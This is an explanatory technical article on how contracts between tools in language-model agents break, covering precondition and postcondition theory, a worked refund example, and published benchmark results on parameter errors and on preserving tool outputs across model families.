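# Contract violations between tools in language-model agents: how they arise, how they are detected and how they are repaired

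## What is a contract between two tools?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return until it has finished a task. A tool can be any named program or service, such as a web search, a database query or a payment system. Most tasks, except very short ones, need several tools in sequence, and the later tools depend on the earlier ones. To refund a customer, for example, an agent has to find the order, then work out the amount, then pay it. The payment tool requires that amount to be in a particular currency and still up to date.

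Software engineers call such expectations a contract. A tool's contract covers what must be true before the tool is called and what should be true of its result and effects afterward. The contract exists even if nobody has written it down.

### How an agent calls a tool

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the agent and connects the model to its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives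 a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Tools in this loop do not usually pass values to each other directly. If the second tool needs an order number that the first returned, the harness takes the number from the first tool and puts it in the prompt. The model must then write the number out again in its next call, which the harness delivers to the second tool. The value can change at every stage, whereas an ordinary program would keep it in a variable and pass on the same bits.

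The model learns how to call a tool from the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and types that the tool accepts or returns. A schema for a refund tool might require a text field for the order number and a numeric field for the amount. Many harnesses obtain their tools and schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. The MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port, since one kind of connection serves many different devices.

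Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page from July 2026, requires every tool to have an input schema and makes an output schema optional. A server that declares an output schema must return structured results that fit it, and the client, which acts for the harness, should check that they do. This check can miss a wrong unit. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool's output schema gives `temperature` the type "number" and mentions Celsius only in a free-text description, so a validator would accept a Fahrenheit reading of 72.

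*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) distinguishes a schema, which describes how to call a tool, from a contract, which describes when the call is appropriate and what state results from it. In the paper, a contract lists the state variables a tool requires, the ones it produces, a risk label and an optional cost. For example, a tool that updates a calendar requires an event identifier, produces an updated event and gets a high risk label because it changes something outside the agent. The paper also notes that documentation often describes a result as a person would see it, such as a list of search hits, even though the next tool needs one particular identifier from that list.

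The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no session that ties one call to the next, so a server that has to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier from the first tool and requires it as an argument later. The MCP specification makes the model responsible for passing on that identifier, which the protocol treats as an ordinary string. A returned value that a later call must reuse in this way is an artifact.

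Some earlier servers hid the link instead. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, describes a hypothetical shop whose `checkout` tool takes no arguments because the server remembers the cart. A person reviewing that call can't see what the agent is about to buy. Madabhushi, whose company Scalekit sells authentication software for agents, recommends explicit identifiers, but he concedes that if a user has three open carts, the agent may still make a valid call with the wrong one.

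### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

The theory behind these contracts is much older than language models. In 1969, C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation that later authors usually write as {P} t {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true before t runs, the postcondition Q will be true when t completes. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same triple to agents. P is a condition on the facts that the system currently trusts, and Q is a condition on those facts together with what the tool has just returned.

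Hoare also gave a rule for combining two steps. If {P} t₁ {R} and {R} t₂ {Q} both hold, then running t₁ and then t₂ takes the system from P to Q. R is, in effect, the contract between the two tools, since t₁ has to establish it and t₂ needs it. t₁ may also establish something stronger, because another of Hoare's rules allows any condition that implies R in its place.

Hoare's triple describes the result only if the program successfully terminates, and he listed an operating system's time limit among the things that might prevent this. This matters for agents because a tool call can time out, and the caller then cannot tell whether Q is true.

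Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned the logic into a method for dividing responsibility. In his example, the client of a Paris courier must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms and 2 metres a side and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier has no obligation. In software, the caller is the client and the called routine is the supplier. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the requirements stated in a fully spelled-out contract need not meet any others.

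Meyer concluded that a routine should never re-check a condition that the contract assigns to its caller, because redundant checks add code, and more code means more bugs. That advice suits callers whose behaviour is fixed by their code, but it suits agents badly. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that a postcondition on a language model's output never holds by construction, and holds only where the surrounding program checks it. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and some newer systems, such as ToolGate, enforce whole contracts around each call.

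Blame becomes harder to assign when values pass from one program to another. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) studies programs that pass functions to one another as values. A program may store a faulty function in one call and use it much later, so the violation appears far from its cause. Findler and Felleisen assign blame to whoever supplied the bad value, so a checker has to track where each obligation began. *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) tightens the rule so that a system should blame a party only if that party controls the flow of values into the failed check. Sometimes the contract itself is at fault. In one of the paper's examples, a contract requires that a function receive only positive numbers, but the contract's own test of the result applies the function to zero. An older checking scheme blamed a component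 that had made no mistake in this case.

### What counts as a violation between tools

An inter-tool contract violation occurs when an earlier tool call doesn't provide what a later one needs, even if each call looks valid alone. It is easy to confuse with two similar faults.

A contract violation is different from a malformed call and from a bad plan. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a malformed call as one that does not comply with the tool's specification because a required parameter is missing, a type is wrong, or the tool does not exist. Anyone with the schema can spot this without knowing what happened earlier in the task. With a bad plan, the agent does the wrong thing even though every value may pass from tool to tool intact. For example, it issues a refund when the customer asked for an exchange.

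In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) distinguish calls that break the schema, calls that fit the schema but fail a runtime precondition, such as a path to a missing file, and calls that fit the schema but do not advance the task. Many violations between tools are failed preconditions that an earlier call should have satisfied. Others fall outside all three categories. For example, a call to the right tool at the right moment, but with an amount a hundred times too large, fits the schema and runs without an error.

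### A worked example

In this invented example, a customer wants a refund for a kettle, and the agent has three tools. `find_order` returns an order number. `quote_refund` takes that order number and returns an amount in cents (4250), a sixteen-digit quote number and an expiry time (14:10). `issue_refund` takes a quote number and an amount, which is documented as being in euros. The tool requires a live quote but does not check the amount against it. Under its documentation, callers must also look up the outcome of an earlier request before repeating it.

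If all goes well, the agent divides the amount by 100, passes on the quote number and pays €42.50 before ten past two. Six things can go wrong in the hand-overs between tools.

| Break | What happens | Who broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The agent copies 4250 into the euro field, and the customer receives €4,250 | The agent |
| Invented number | The agent never requests a quote and makes up a quote number | The agent |
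| Expired quote | The agent waits for the customer to confirm and calls `issue_refund` at 14:12 | The agent, which had the expiry time |
| Outdated amount | `quote_refund` reads an old copy of the order and misses €10 that the shop refunded that morning | `quote_refund` |
| Altered text | A privacy filter in the harness mistakes the quote number for a card number and masks its middle digits | The harness |
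| Repeated refund | `issue_refund` pays, its reply does not arrive in time, and the harness sends the request again without looking up the outcome | The harness |

The outdated amount shows that the last party to handle a value may not have caused the error. The agent converts the figure and passes it on correctly, and the payment tool pays the amount requested. Someone who looked only at the final call would find nothing wrong with it, or would blame the agent. By the test of Dimoulas and colleagues, neither the agent nor the payment tool is at fault, because neither controlled what `quote_refund` read. Similarly, the agent copies the masked quote number exactly as it received it, so the error doesn't show in its own record of the task unless someone has also logged the tool's raw output.

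Some of these verdicts depend on the wording of the contract. If the documentation of `issue_refund` didn't mention the currency, the euro requirement would be a hidden clause in Meyer's sense, and the contract's author would be at fault. If `quote_refund` left out the expiry time, the agent could hardly be blamed for missing it. If a tool's contract guaranteed that each quote would be honoured only once, the tool itself would be in breach if it paid twice. The repeated refund belongs to a wider group of anomalies in which every call succeeds but the effect on the outside world is still wrong.

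### How one break fails the whole task

The route that looks mildest begins when `issue_refund` rejects the expired quote with an error message. The outcome then depends on whether the agent recovers. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a call with an expired identifier return an error that names the problem, so that the model can create a new identifier. It warns that models are less likely to fix errors in the structure of the request itself, such as an unknown tool name. Recovery also uses up steps. Sigdel and Baral ran their agents under limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps, with the final answer counting as one. The refund needs four steps, three for calls and one for the answer. A single expired quote raises the total to six by adding a second quote and a second payment attempt, so an agent with a limit of five fails even if it responds perfectly to the error.

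In other cases, the wrong value passes every check and ends up in the final state of the task, as the €4,250 does. This is a silent failure, a wrong result or action that produces no error message, and the agent will probably report that the refund went through. A person who reviewed the result might catch the error. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 open-source agentic systems where a program calls a model. They found that 48% of the model outputs determined what the program did next or were themselves run as code, and that 73% of those outputs never reached a person. Their study concerns the boundary between program and model, which the arguments of a tool call also cross.

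The agent may also invent a missing value. Suppose `find_order` finds two kettles and returns a request for the customer's postcode instead of the order number the agent needs. The agent can ask for the postcode, or it can make up a plausible order number. If the shop uses long random identifiers, a made-up value will almost never match one, so the next tool will reject it and return an error. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, the guess may well belong to another customer. The specification advises servers to use opaque identifiers, which discourage guessing, and to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier it presents. Without that check, the next tool would accept an invented number that matches another customer's order.

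### Long chains

Small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 hand-overs and each holds independently with probability 0.98. The probability that all of them hold is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one task in three contains at least one break. With 50 hand-overs, the probability that all hold drops to about 0.36. For all 20 hand-overs to hold 95% of the time, each would have to hold with probability of about 0.997.

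Real errors are not independent, so the probability that all 20 hand-overs hold depends on how often breaks occur in the same task. If each hand-over breaks 2% of the time, that probability can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98. It is 0.60 if no two breaks ever occur in the same task, because their probabilities then add up to 0.40, and 0.98 if all 20 breaks always occur together, in the same 2% of tasks.

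Broken hand-overs probably cluster to some extent. An agent that misreads cents as euros once is likely to do so again with the same tool, and a faulty filter in the harness will mask every quote number of the same length. As Bolin explains, each tool result also stays in the prompt for the steps that follow, so every later call can pick up the same wrong order number. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation, and an identifier lost at that point is lost to all later calls. The dependence can also help, because error messages stay in the prompt too and may steer the agent away from the same mistake. The simple multiplication also leaves out the possibility that the agent notices a broken hand-over, repairs it and still completes the task.

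It is therefore risky to convert an error rate per call into a failure rate per task. Two agents might each process 20 refunds per task and get the unit wrong in 2% of refunds. The first makes its errors at random, so a third of its tasks contain an error, usually just one. The second misreads the tool's documentation in one task out of fifty and overpays all 20 customers in that task.

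## How do agents mishandle values passed between tools?

Whether an agent has mishandled a value depends on what the later call needed from the earlier one. The later call may need a value that only the earlier tool could supply (a value dependency) or a state that only the earlier tool could create (a state dependency). Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained agents to run independent calls in parallel, so they had to work out which calls were independent. In one of their examples of a value dependency, a recipe tool needs a cocktail's identifier, which comes only from the tool that lists the cocktails. In an example of a state dependency, a tool can add a table to a document only if an earlier call has created the document. Two weather tools that both take the user's coordinates do not depend on each other.

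Yue and colleagues had three language models vote on dependencies between pairs of tools from a library of 50,011 interfaces, with a fourth model to break ties. They counted 43,087 hard dependencies, in which the later tool requires a value or state from the earlier one, and 104,416 soft ones, in which the order is common but optional. About a third of the tools had neither. These figures are estimates because the models judged from descriptions and lists of fields.

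In the refund example, `issue_refund` depends on `quote_refund` for both a value and a state. It needs the quote number, which only `quote_refund` can supply, and a live quote, which `quote_refund` creates. After 14:10 the agent still has the right number, but the quote is no longer live.

### Tracing a value to its source

Dependencies are harder to find in the record of a finished task, because one call often follows another without depending on it. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns recorded agent runs into fixed workflows. It accepts a dependency only if an argument of the later call contains a value traceable to the earlier tool and every other origin can be ruled out. The other origins are the user's messages, the standing context, default values in the schema and the outputs of all other earlier calls. If any of these remains possible, it marks the dependency as "suspected"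 and does not use it to order the workflow.

The quote number in the refund example passes this test if the customer never mentioned it and no other tool returned it. The order number might not pass, because the agent could have copied it from the customer's first message if it appeared there. In that case, the link from `find_order` to `quote_refund` is only suspected. The same is true of the amount if the customer wrote that the kettle cost €42.50.

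El Yadouni and Li tried a simple automatic version of the rule on 3,350 template-generated travel dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. It found 94.3% of them, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. When they instead treated every two consecutive calls as dependent, only 58.4% of the reported dependencies were real, so call order alone is poor evidence. Much of the rule's success came from choosing the most recent call when several earlier ones could have supplied a value. When the program accepted only values with a single possible source, every dependency it reported was real, but it found just 7.1% of the known ones. The program had no access to tool outputs, and without them it is much harder to rule out a possible source. Logging outputs as well as calls would therefore make bad values easier to trace.

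Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, approach the same links from the other direction. They generate training conversations for agents and declare the source of each argument before they fill it in. It can come from the initial state of the environment, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or something new that the user supplies. A fifth label marks arguments whose declared source turned out to be unusable. The result is an argument dependency graph, in which each node is one argument of one call, and an edge connects it to an earlier occurrence of the same value. For an argument v, the chain length is

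L(v) = turn(v) − origin(v),

where turn(v) is the turn of the conversation in which a call uses the value, and origin(v) is the turn in which the value first appeared. An argument with a chain length of at least 1 counts as dependent.

Suppose the refund agent finds the order and gets a quote in turn 1, asks the customer to confirm, and pays in turn 2. The quote number has a chain length of 1, while the order number has a chain length of 0 because the agent used it in the turn it arrived. If the agent made all three calls in turn 1, every chain length would be 0, even though `issue_refund` would still need the quote number. Chain length therefore measures how many turns an agent has to carry a value, and it misses dependencies within a turn. It is also unclear how the graph would treat the amount, which the agent converts from 4250 cents to 42.50 euros. El Yadouni and Li have a separate class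 for values that the agent transforms.

### Five kinds of parameter failure

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied in detail how agents fill in parameters, the named inputs of a tool. Three annotators read runs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to call tools, and sorted its errors into five categories:

- **Missing information.** The agent leaves out something the task requires. A user asks about the likely gender of someone called Alex from the United States, and the agent passes only the name.
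- **Redundant information.** The agent adds a restriction that nobody requested, such as limiting a job search to the United States.
- **Hallucinated name.** The agent invents a parameter, such as `page_size` for a tool that has none.
- **Task deviation.** The value does not fit the task. The user asks about Australia, and the agent sets the region to "US".
- **Specification mismatch.** The value breaks the documented type, range or format, as when the agent writes "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

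They then tested which inputs cause these failures. They collected 600 runs from each of four models, used the correct behaviour as the reference, and changed the inputs in 15 ways, giving 9,000 altered runs per model. A run failed if the agent's parameters showed any of the five problems when compared with the reference.

Six of the changes affected the tool documentation. The researchers removed the descriptions of required parameters, removed the usage examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, stated wrong data types, swapped the descriptions of two parameters, or reordered the descriptions. In four other changes, they removed the first or last piece of parameter information from the user's query, made its wording more complicated, or added distracting details. The remaining five affected what tools returned. The researchers replaced field names with meaningless ones such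 as "Object_1", prefixed identifiers with "ID_", rewrote field names in camel case or with underscores, or broke the JSON format.

Two changes did by far the most damage: wrong data types in the documentation and information missing from the query.

| Model | Wrong types: task deviation | Wrong types: specification mismatch | Information removed from query: task deviation | Altered tool results: task deviation |
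|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.0% | 23.2% | 58.2–58.8% | 18.3–20.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 24.0% | 50.5–51.3% | 13.5–20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 14.2% | 20.5% | 41.7–44.3% | 5.8–9.3% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 37.8% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 0.7–3.7% |

When the query lacked a value, the models tended to make one up. At most about 12% of the wrong values closely resembled the reference. The experiment used single-turn conversations, so an agent could not get the missing value by asking the user. Some agents called another tool to look it up, and their runs succeeded.

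The rate of invented parameter names never exceeded 3.7% for any model under any change. The changes had little effect on this rate, so Xiong and colleagues attribute these errors to the models. Missing information rose most when the documentation lacked descriptions, reaching 22.2% for ToolLLaMA-v2 and 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

The altered tool results are the closest match to a value passed between tools, and they seem to have done little harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated from the task in about 19% of these runs, but it also did so in 20.7% of runs where the researchers only reordered the documentation. Much of that 19% would probably have occurred without any change. Most of the alterations also changed only the labels or format of the returned values. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether agents can find a value under an unfamiliar name than of what they do with a wrong value.

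### When one failure leads to another

More than half of the failed runs in this experiment contained several kinds of failure. Every category except hallucinated names tended to occur with task deviation, and this link was strongest for redundant information. Xiong and colleagues call this a transfer effect. For example, an extra restriction narrows what a tool returns, and the agent then reasons from the narrower result.

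In one reported case, an agent had to find the first three papers on dark matter and made up the identifier list "0,1,2,3". The tool rejected the format. The agent said it would use only valid identifiers, but it submitted the same list, got the same error and gave up.

Failures can occur together without one causing the other, though. A vague query, for example, could produce both a missing parameter and a wrong one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested causation more directly with seven models by running each task twice, once normally and once with a single wrong but schema-valid argument planted in the first tool call. The share of tasks with an error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 runs that were correct without the planted argument, 286 went wrong with it.

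This is good evidence that one bad argument can ruin a task, but weaker evidence that errors multiply, because in 157 of those 286 runs the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument and the original error remained uncorrected. Another 48 runs ended incomplete, the agent refused to continue in 39, and it fabricated something in 27. In the other 230 of the 516 runs, the final result was still correct. The effect varied by model and was large for five of the seven, ranging from 24.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini to 36.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

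A wrong argument can result from an earlier mistake. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks the wrong tool because the tools have confusing names, then fills in arguments that suit that tool. A scorer that checks only the arguments would record an argument error. The benchmark records the visible symptom and the earliest cause separately, and calls the case a cascade if they differ.

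### What newer models get wrong

None of the models in Xiong and colleagues' experiment was still current by 2026. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) returned to a set of office tasks from 2024 and found that several common errors had completely or almost disappeared. GPT-4 used to send email to the wrong address because it imitated the `name@example.com` in a tool's documentation. Current models look up the real address with the tool provided, apart from one lapse by GPT-5.5. They also no longer update the wrong calendar event, but they still make basic mistakes when they interpret retrieved data.

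*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) also found that agents used wrong parameter types or invented parameters less often than they chose the wrong tool or made redundant calls. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which scored calls to seven MCP servers, inaccurate values were the main argument problem in 223 records, compared with 35 for format, 31 for type and 11 for parameter names. Only 42% of all records had perfect arguments.

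Progress on form has been uneven, however, and a model that handles familiar tools well may still struggle with the form of a new one. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests agents on unfamiliar tools in puzzles of increasing difficulty. At the second level, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per puzzle, compared with 0.7 times for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Opus 4.6. With the climate tools of *GCA Framework* (2026), badly structured calls were more common than wrong or missing arguments for both GPT-5 (19.8% against 11.9%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (18.6% against 14.7%).

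*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports two cases of mishandled hand-overs between tools. In one, GPT-4o retrieved ZIP codes with one tool and passed them to a distance tool that expected place identifiers. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the same test. In the other, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave a verification tool an identifier in the wrong form. The tool did not find the traveller, and both models stopped without checking whether the identifier was the problem. Ten other models, including GPT-5.5, handled this case correctly. These are single cases, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

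### Calls made before their inputs exist

An agent may also call a tool before obtaining its inputs, which *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) terms an inaccessible call. In the paper's travel-planning tasks, each tool uses what the preceding ones produced. For example, an agent searches for destinations and then runs the second filter on the results without having run the first, even though the prompt states the correct order of the basic steps.

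They counted these calls for ten models on 381 five-step tasks. For comparison, they also counted calls with a wrong tool name or malformed parameters.

| Model | Inaccessible calls | Wrong names or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 347 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0 |
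| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 19 |

The models made 1,093 inaccessible calls in total, and 49 with wrong names or parameters. Three models made about 90% of the inaccessible calls, so the problem was far from universal even in 2025. About one in five of GPT-4o's calls was invalid, almost always because it was inaccessible. Qian and colleagues conclude that models that make inaccessible calls lose track of which steps they have finished and which inputs they have. Model size does not explain the differences well, since the small Qwen3-8B made only 6 inaccessible calls and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 made 314.

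CostBench can detect these calls because its environment keeps a list of everything the agent has obtained. The schemas alone would not be enough. For example, one tool chooses a means of transport and requires a `LocationPreference`, an identifier that an earlier tool returns. Its schema lists the four permitted kinds of transport but describes the identifier only as a string, so any made-up text would fit.

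### What a schema can catch

In the simplest hand-over errors, the value has the wrong type. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 944 problem reports from 21 open-source multi-agent projects. In one report, about the CrewAI framework, a manager agent delegated work to other agents through a tool whose schema expected text, but it passed dictionaries (sets of named values). These failed the type check, and the developer who reported the problem proposed a fixed JSON format for the messages.

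Problems with tools made up 9.2% of the reports, and most of these were crashes or calls to the wrong function. The figure is a poor measure of silent failures because developers can report only the bugs they notice, and a wrong but well-formed value doesn't stop the program as a type error does.

The refund example shows how far a schema can help with five kinds of error.

| Error | In the refund example | Can a schema catch it? |
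|---|---|---|
| Type | The agent passes the entire result of `quote_refund` as the quote number | Yes |
| Field | The agent omits the amount, or puts it in a field that does not exist | Yes, if the schema requires the amount and forbids extra fields |
| Identity | The agent passes the number of another customer's quote | No; a required pattern would catch only the wrong kind of number |
| Unit | The agent enters 4250 in the euro field | No, unless the amount exceeds a stated maximum |
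| Order | The agent calls `issue_refund` before it has a quote | No; the schema can require a quote number, but not a real quote |

A schema check can miss even field errors if two fields have the same type. If the refund tool also took an order number as text, an agent could swap the order number and the quote number without violating the schema. Requiring the quote number to have sixteen digits would catch the swap, as long as order numbers have a different format.

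Many schemas leave out units or mention them only in a description. The system in *GCA Framework* attaches units, timestamps and locations to tool results and validates the units along with the schema. If `quote_refund` labelled its amount "cents", a program could compare that label with the unit `issue_refund` expects, which is euros, and stop the call before it paid out €4,250.

Many systems now use constrained decoding, which enforces the schema while the model writes the call. *WorkBench Revisited* attributes the disappearance of badly formatted calls partly to this technique and partly to more training on tool use. But constrained decoding does not determine which of the legal values is right, as *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out. It may also hide a mistake in the order of calls. If an agent tries to call `issue_refund` before it has a quote, the schema requires a quote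 number, so the model can complete the call only by inventing one.

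## How do model families differ in preserving tool outputs?

A schema cannot show whether a quote number is the one that `quote_refund` returned, or whether the quote has expired. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well 38 language models from 15 families meet these two requirements. An agent had to use each returned value before it expired and pass it on without changing a character. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%, and newer or larger models did not always beat older or smaller ones.

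### Observation contracts

Wang and colleagues use the term observation contract for a value that a tool returns, together with the limits on its later use. They write it as

C = (o, t_issue, τ, π),

where o is the artifact, t_issue is the time at which the tool issued it, τ is its lifetime, and π is a check that gives 1 for an acceptable copy and 0 for any other. The lifetime defines a validity window,

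W(C) = [t_issue, t_issue + τ),

which includes the moment of issue but not the moment of expiry. If the agent submits a copy o′ at time t′, it satisfies the contract only if t′ lies in W(C) and π(o′) = 1. The first condition is temporal validity and the second is byte-level integrity. A task with several contracts succeeds only if the agent satisfies every one.

In the benchmark, π compares SHA-256 hashes, which are 256-bit fingerprints of text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. Real services use other checks for the same purpose, such as a cryptographic signature or a version marker.

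A signed web address shows how the two conditions combine. Cloud storage services issue these to give temporary access to a private file. Suppose a tool issues one for an invoice 100 seconds into a task, and the address expires at 160 seconds. The address contains the text `invoices%2Fmay.pdf`, where `%2F` stands for a slash, and the service computed the signature over exactly that text.

| Copy submitted | At 130 seconds (valid) | At 170 seconds (expired) |
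|---|---|---|
| Intact | The service returns the invoice | The service refuses, and a new address solves the problem |
| Altered: `%2F` has become `/` | The service refuses because the signature does not match | The service refuses, and a new address solves only half of the problem |

If something on the way to the service always rewrites `%2F`, it will corrupt every new address too, so an agent that responds to each refusal by requesting another address will never get the invoice. Wang and colleagues prove that all four combinations of timing and copy quality can occur under any such contract, but the proof only requires picking one time inside the window and one outside it, and one good copy and one bad. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents make the two errors separately.

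The definition applies only to values that the agent should copy exactly. In the refund example, it applies to the quote number but not to the amount, which the agent has to convert from cents to euros.

### How the benchmark works

ContractBench has 33 tasks modelled on common web services. The agent may have to download files through signed addresses, log in through OAuth (a standard that lets one service grant another limited access), sign a request, wait out a rate limit or collect a list page by page. Each task includes a small web server that simulates the outside service, and the agent sees only a written instruction and the server's responses. Four tasks mainly test timing, five mainly test integrity, and 24 test both.

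The tasks use a virtual clock, so a slow network cannot make an artifact expire. In one example, the agent receives three signed URLs with lifetimes of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Each download takes 8 seconds, so the downloads start at 0, 8 and 16 seconds. The agent gets all three files if it starts with the 10-second URL, but if it leaves that URL until last, the URL has expired by the time the agent reaches it.

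In tasks that mainly test integrity, the agent must pass on a long value exactly. In the hardest of these memory tests, which the results group with the mixed tasks, the agent must carry an 8,192-byte address through a conversation. Some tasks also imitate software that alters values on their way to the server, so the model is not always the cause of a failure.

A program reads the server's log and scores the run. It ignores what the agent writes about its own work, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a success it did not achieve. Each run gets one of 15 labels:

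- **Success.** The agent satisfied every contract.
- **Four timing failures.** The agent used an expired artifact, exceeded a rate limit, called a service during scheduled downtime, or tried to overwrite a record on the basis of an old version.
- **Nine integrity failures.** These include a wrong value, a missing field, an altered token and a signature that does not match.
- **Other.** The run failed in some way that the remaining labels do not cover.

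If several things go wrong in one run, the program keeps only the most severe label. The integrity group is also much wider than the formal definition, since it includes leaving out a required field, taking a forbidden shortcut, and retrying before a waiting period has ended, which would ordinarily count as a timing error. A high count of "integrity" failures therefore doesn't mean that a model often garbles text.

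Wang and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task and ran each one on ten random variants. All 330 runs passed, so every task has a correct sequence of calls that the scoring program accepts. The study has no human baseline, so it is less certain that a capable person could find that sequence from the instruction alone.

Each model attempted each of the 33 tasks three times, for a total of 99 runs, or episodes, per model. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0. Among 733 model-task pairs with at least two runs, 86.6% gave the same result every time, so the 99 episodes provide much less information than 99 independent trials would. If the 33 tasks were a random sample of this kind of work and repeats added no information, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

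### Scores across families

The table gives the total for eleven of the models and the number of successful episodes in each group of tasks, calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Timing (of 12) | Integrity (of 15) | Both (of 72) | Total (of 99) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 15 | 53 | 77 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 13 | 55 | 74 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 12 | 51 | 70 | 70.7% |
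| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 | 13 | 49 | 70 | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 12 | 49 | 69 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6 | 11 | 45 | 62 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 10 | 37 | 51 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 7 | 37 | 48 | 48.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 3 | 6 | 29 | 38 | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7.1% |

(The paper's main table rounds GPT-5.2's score to 74.8%, but 74 out of 99 is 74.7%.)

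A model's family predicts its score poorly. OpenAI's models range from 23.2% to 74.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.2%, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3.5-397B, an openly available model, did as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length, passed no episodes, and neither did 14 smaller or less trained models in the full table. That table has 39 rows, not the stated 38.

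Opus 4.6 succeeded in three more episodes than GPT-5.2, which is almost no evidence that it is better. Repeated runs of a task mostly agree, so a three-episode gap usually comes from a single task. Opus passed all three runs of the task about waiting out a rate limit, and GPT-5.2 failed all three. Without that task, both models would have 74 successes out of 96. GPT-5.2 passed all three runs of a task that requires undoing earlier steps across several services, and Opus failed all three.

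Opus 4.6's pass rate was 77.8%, and its failures were concentrated in a few tasks rather than spread randomly. It passed 25 tasks on every attempt and seven on none, and those seven account for 21 of its 22 failures. This is fairly good news for someone who deploys such a model, since a failure that always occurs on the same kind of task is easier to find in testing than one that occurs only occasionally.

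All 14 models with per-task results failed the same four of the seven tasks: checking a server's certificate, acquiring a lock shared between machines, keeping a log of events consistent, and recalling the 8,192-byte address. A model that fails all four can score at most 87 out of 99, or 87.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the recall failures to a limit of current model design. They may be right, but the task's instruction could also be unclear, and only a human baseline would show which explanation is correct.

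Wang and colleagues also argue that timing and integrity are separate abilities, and that models near the top on one collapse on the other. The scores support the first claim better than the second. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 4 of the 12 timing episodes, but passed 0, 7 and 10 of the 15 integrity episodes, respectively. But no model at the top on one collapsed on the other. Opus 4.6 led on both, and the weaker models were mostly weak on both. The timing group also has only four tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in the table to pass the one that tests how agents space out their retries, which it did once.

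The paper also claims, based on the rate-limit task, that more capable models do worse because they retry too aggressively. Its text gives GPT-4o a pass rate of 0.80 on this task, which three runs cannot produce. In the detailed results, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each passed one of three runs and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed none, so the decline within OpenAI's models is a difference of one run. Opus 4.6 passed all three, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-397B each passed two.

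### Does a bigger model do better?

Scores change most sharply with size in Qwen 3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The 4-billion-parameter (4B) version scored 0%, the 9B version 56.6%, the 27B version 64.6% and the 397B version 70.7%. The 27B score is uncertain, because the results by task imply about 62% and another passage gives 76.5%, but with either figure the largest jump is still between 4B and 9B.

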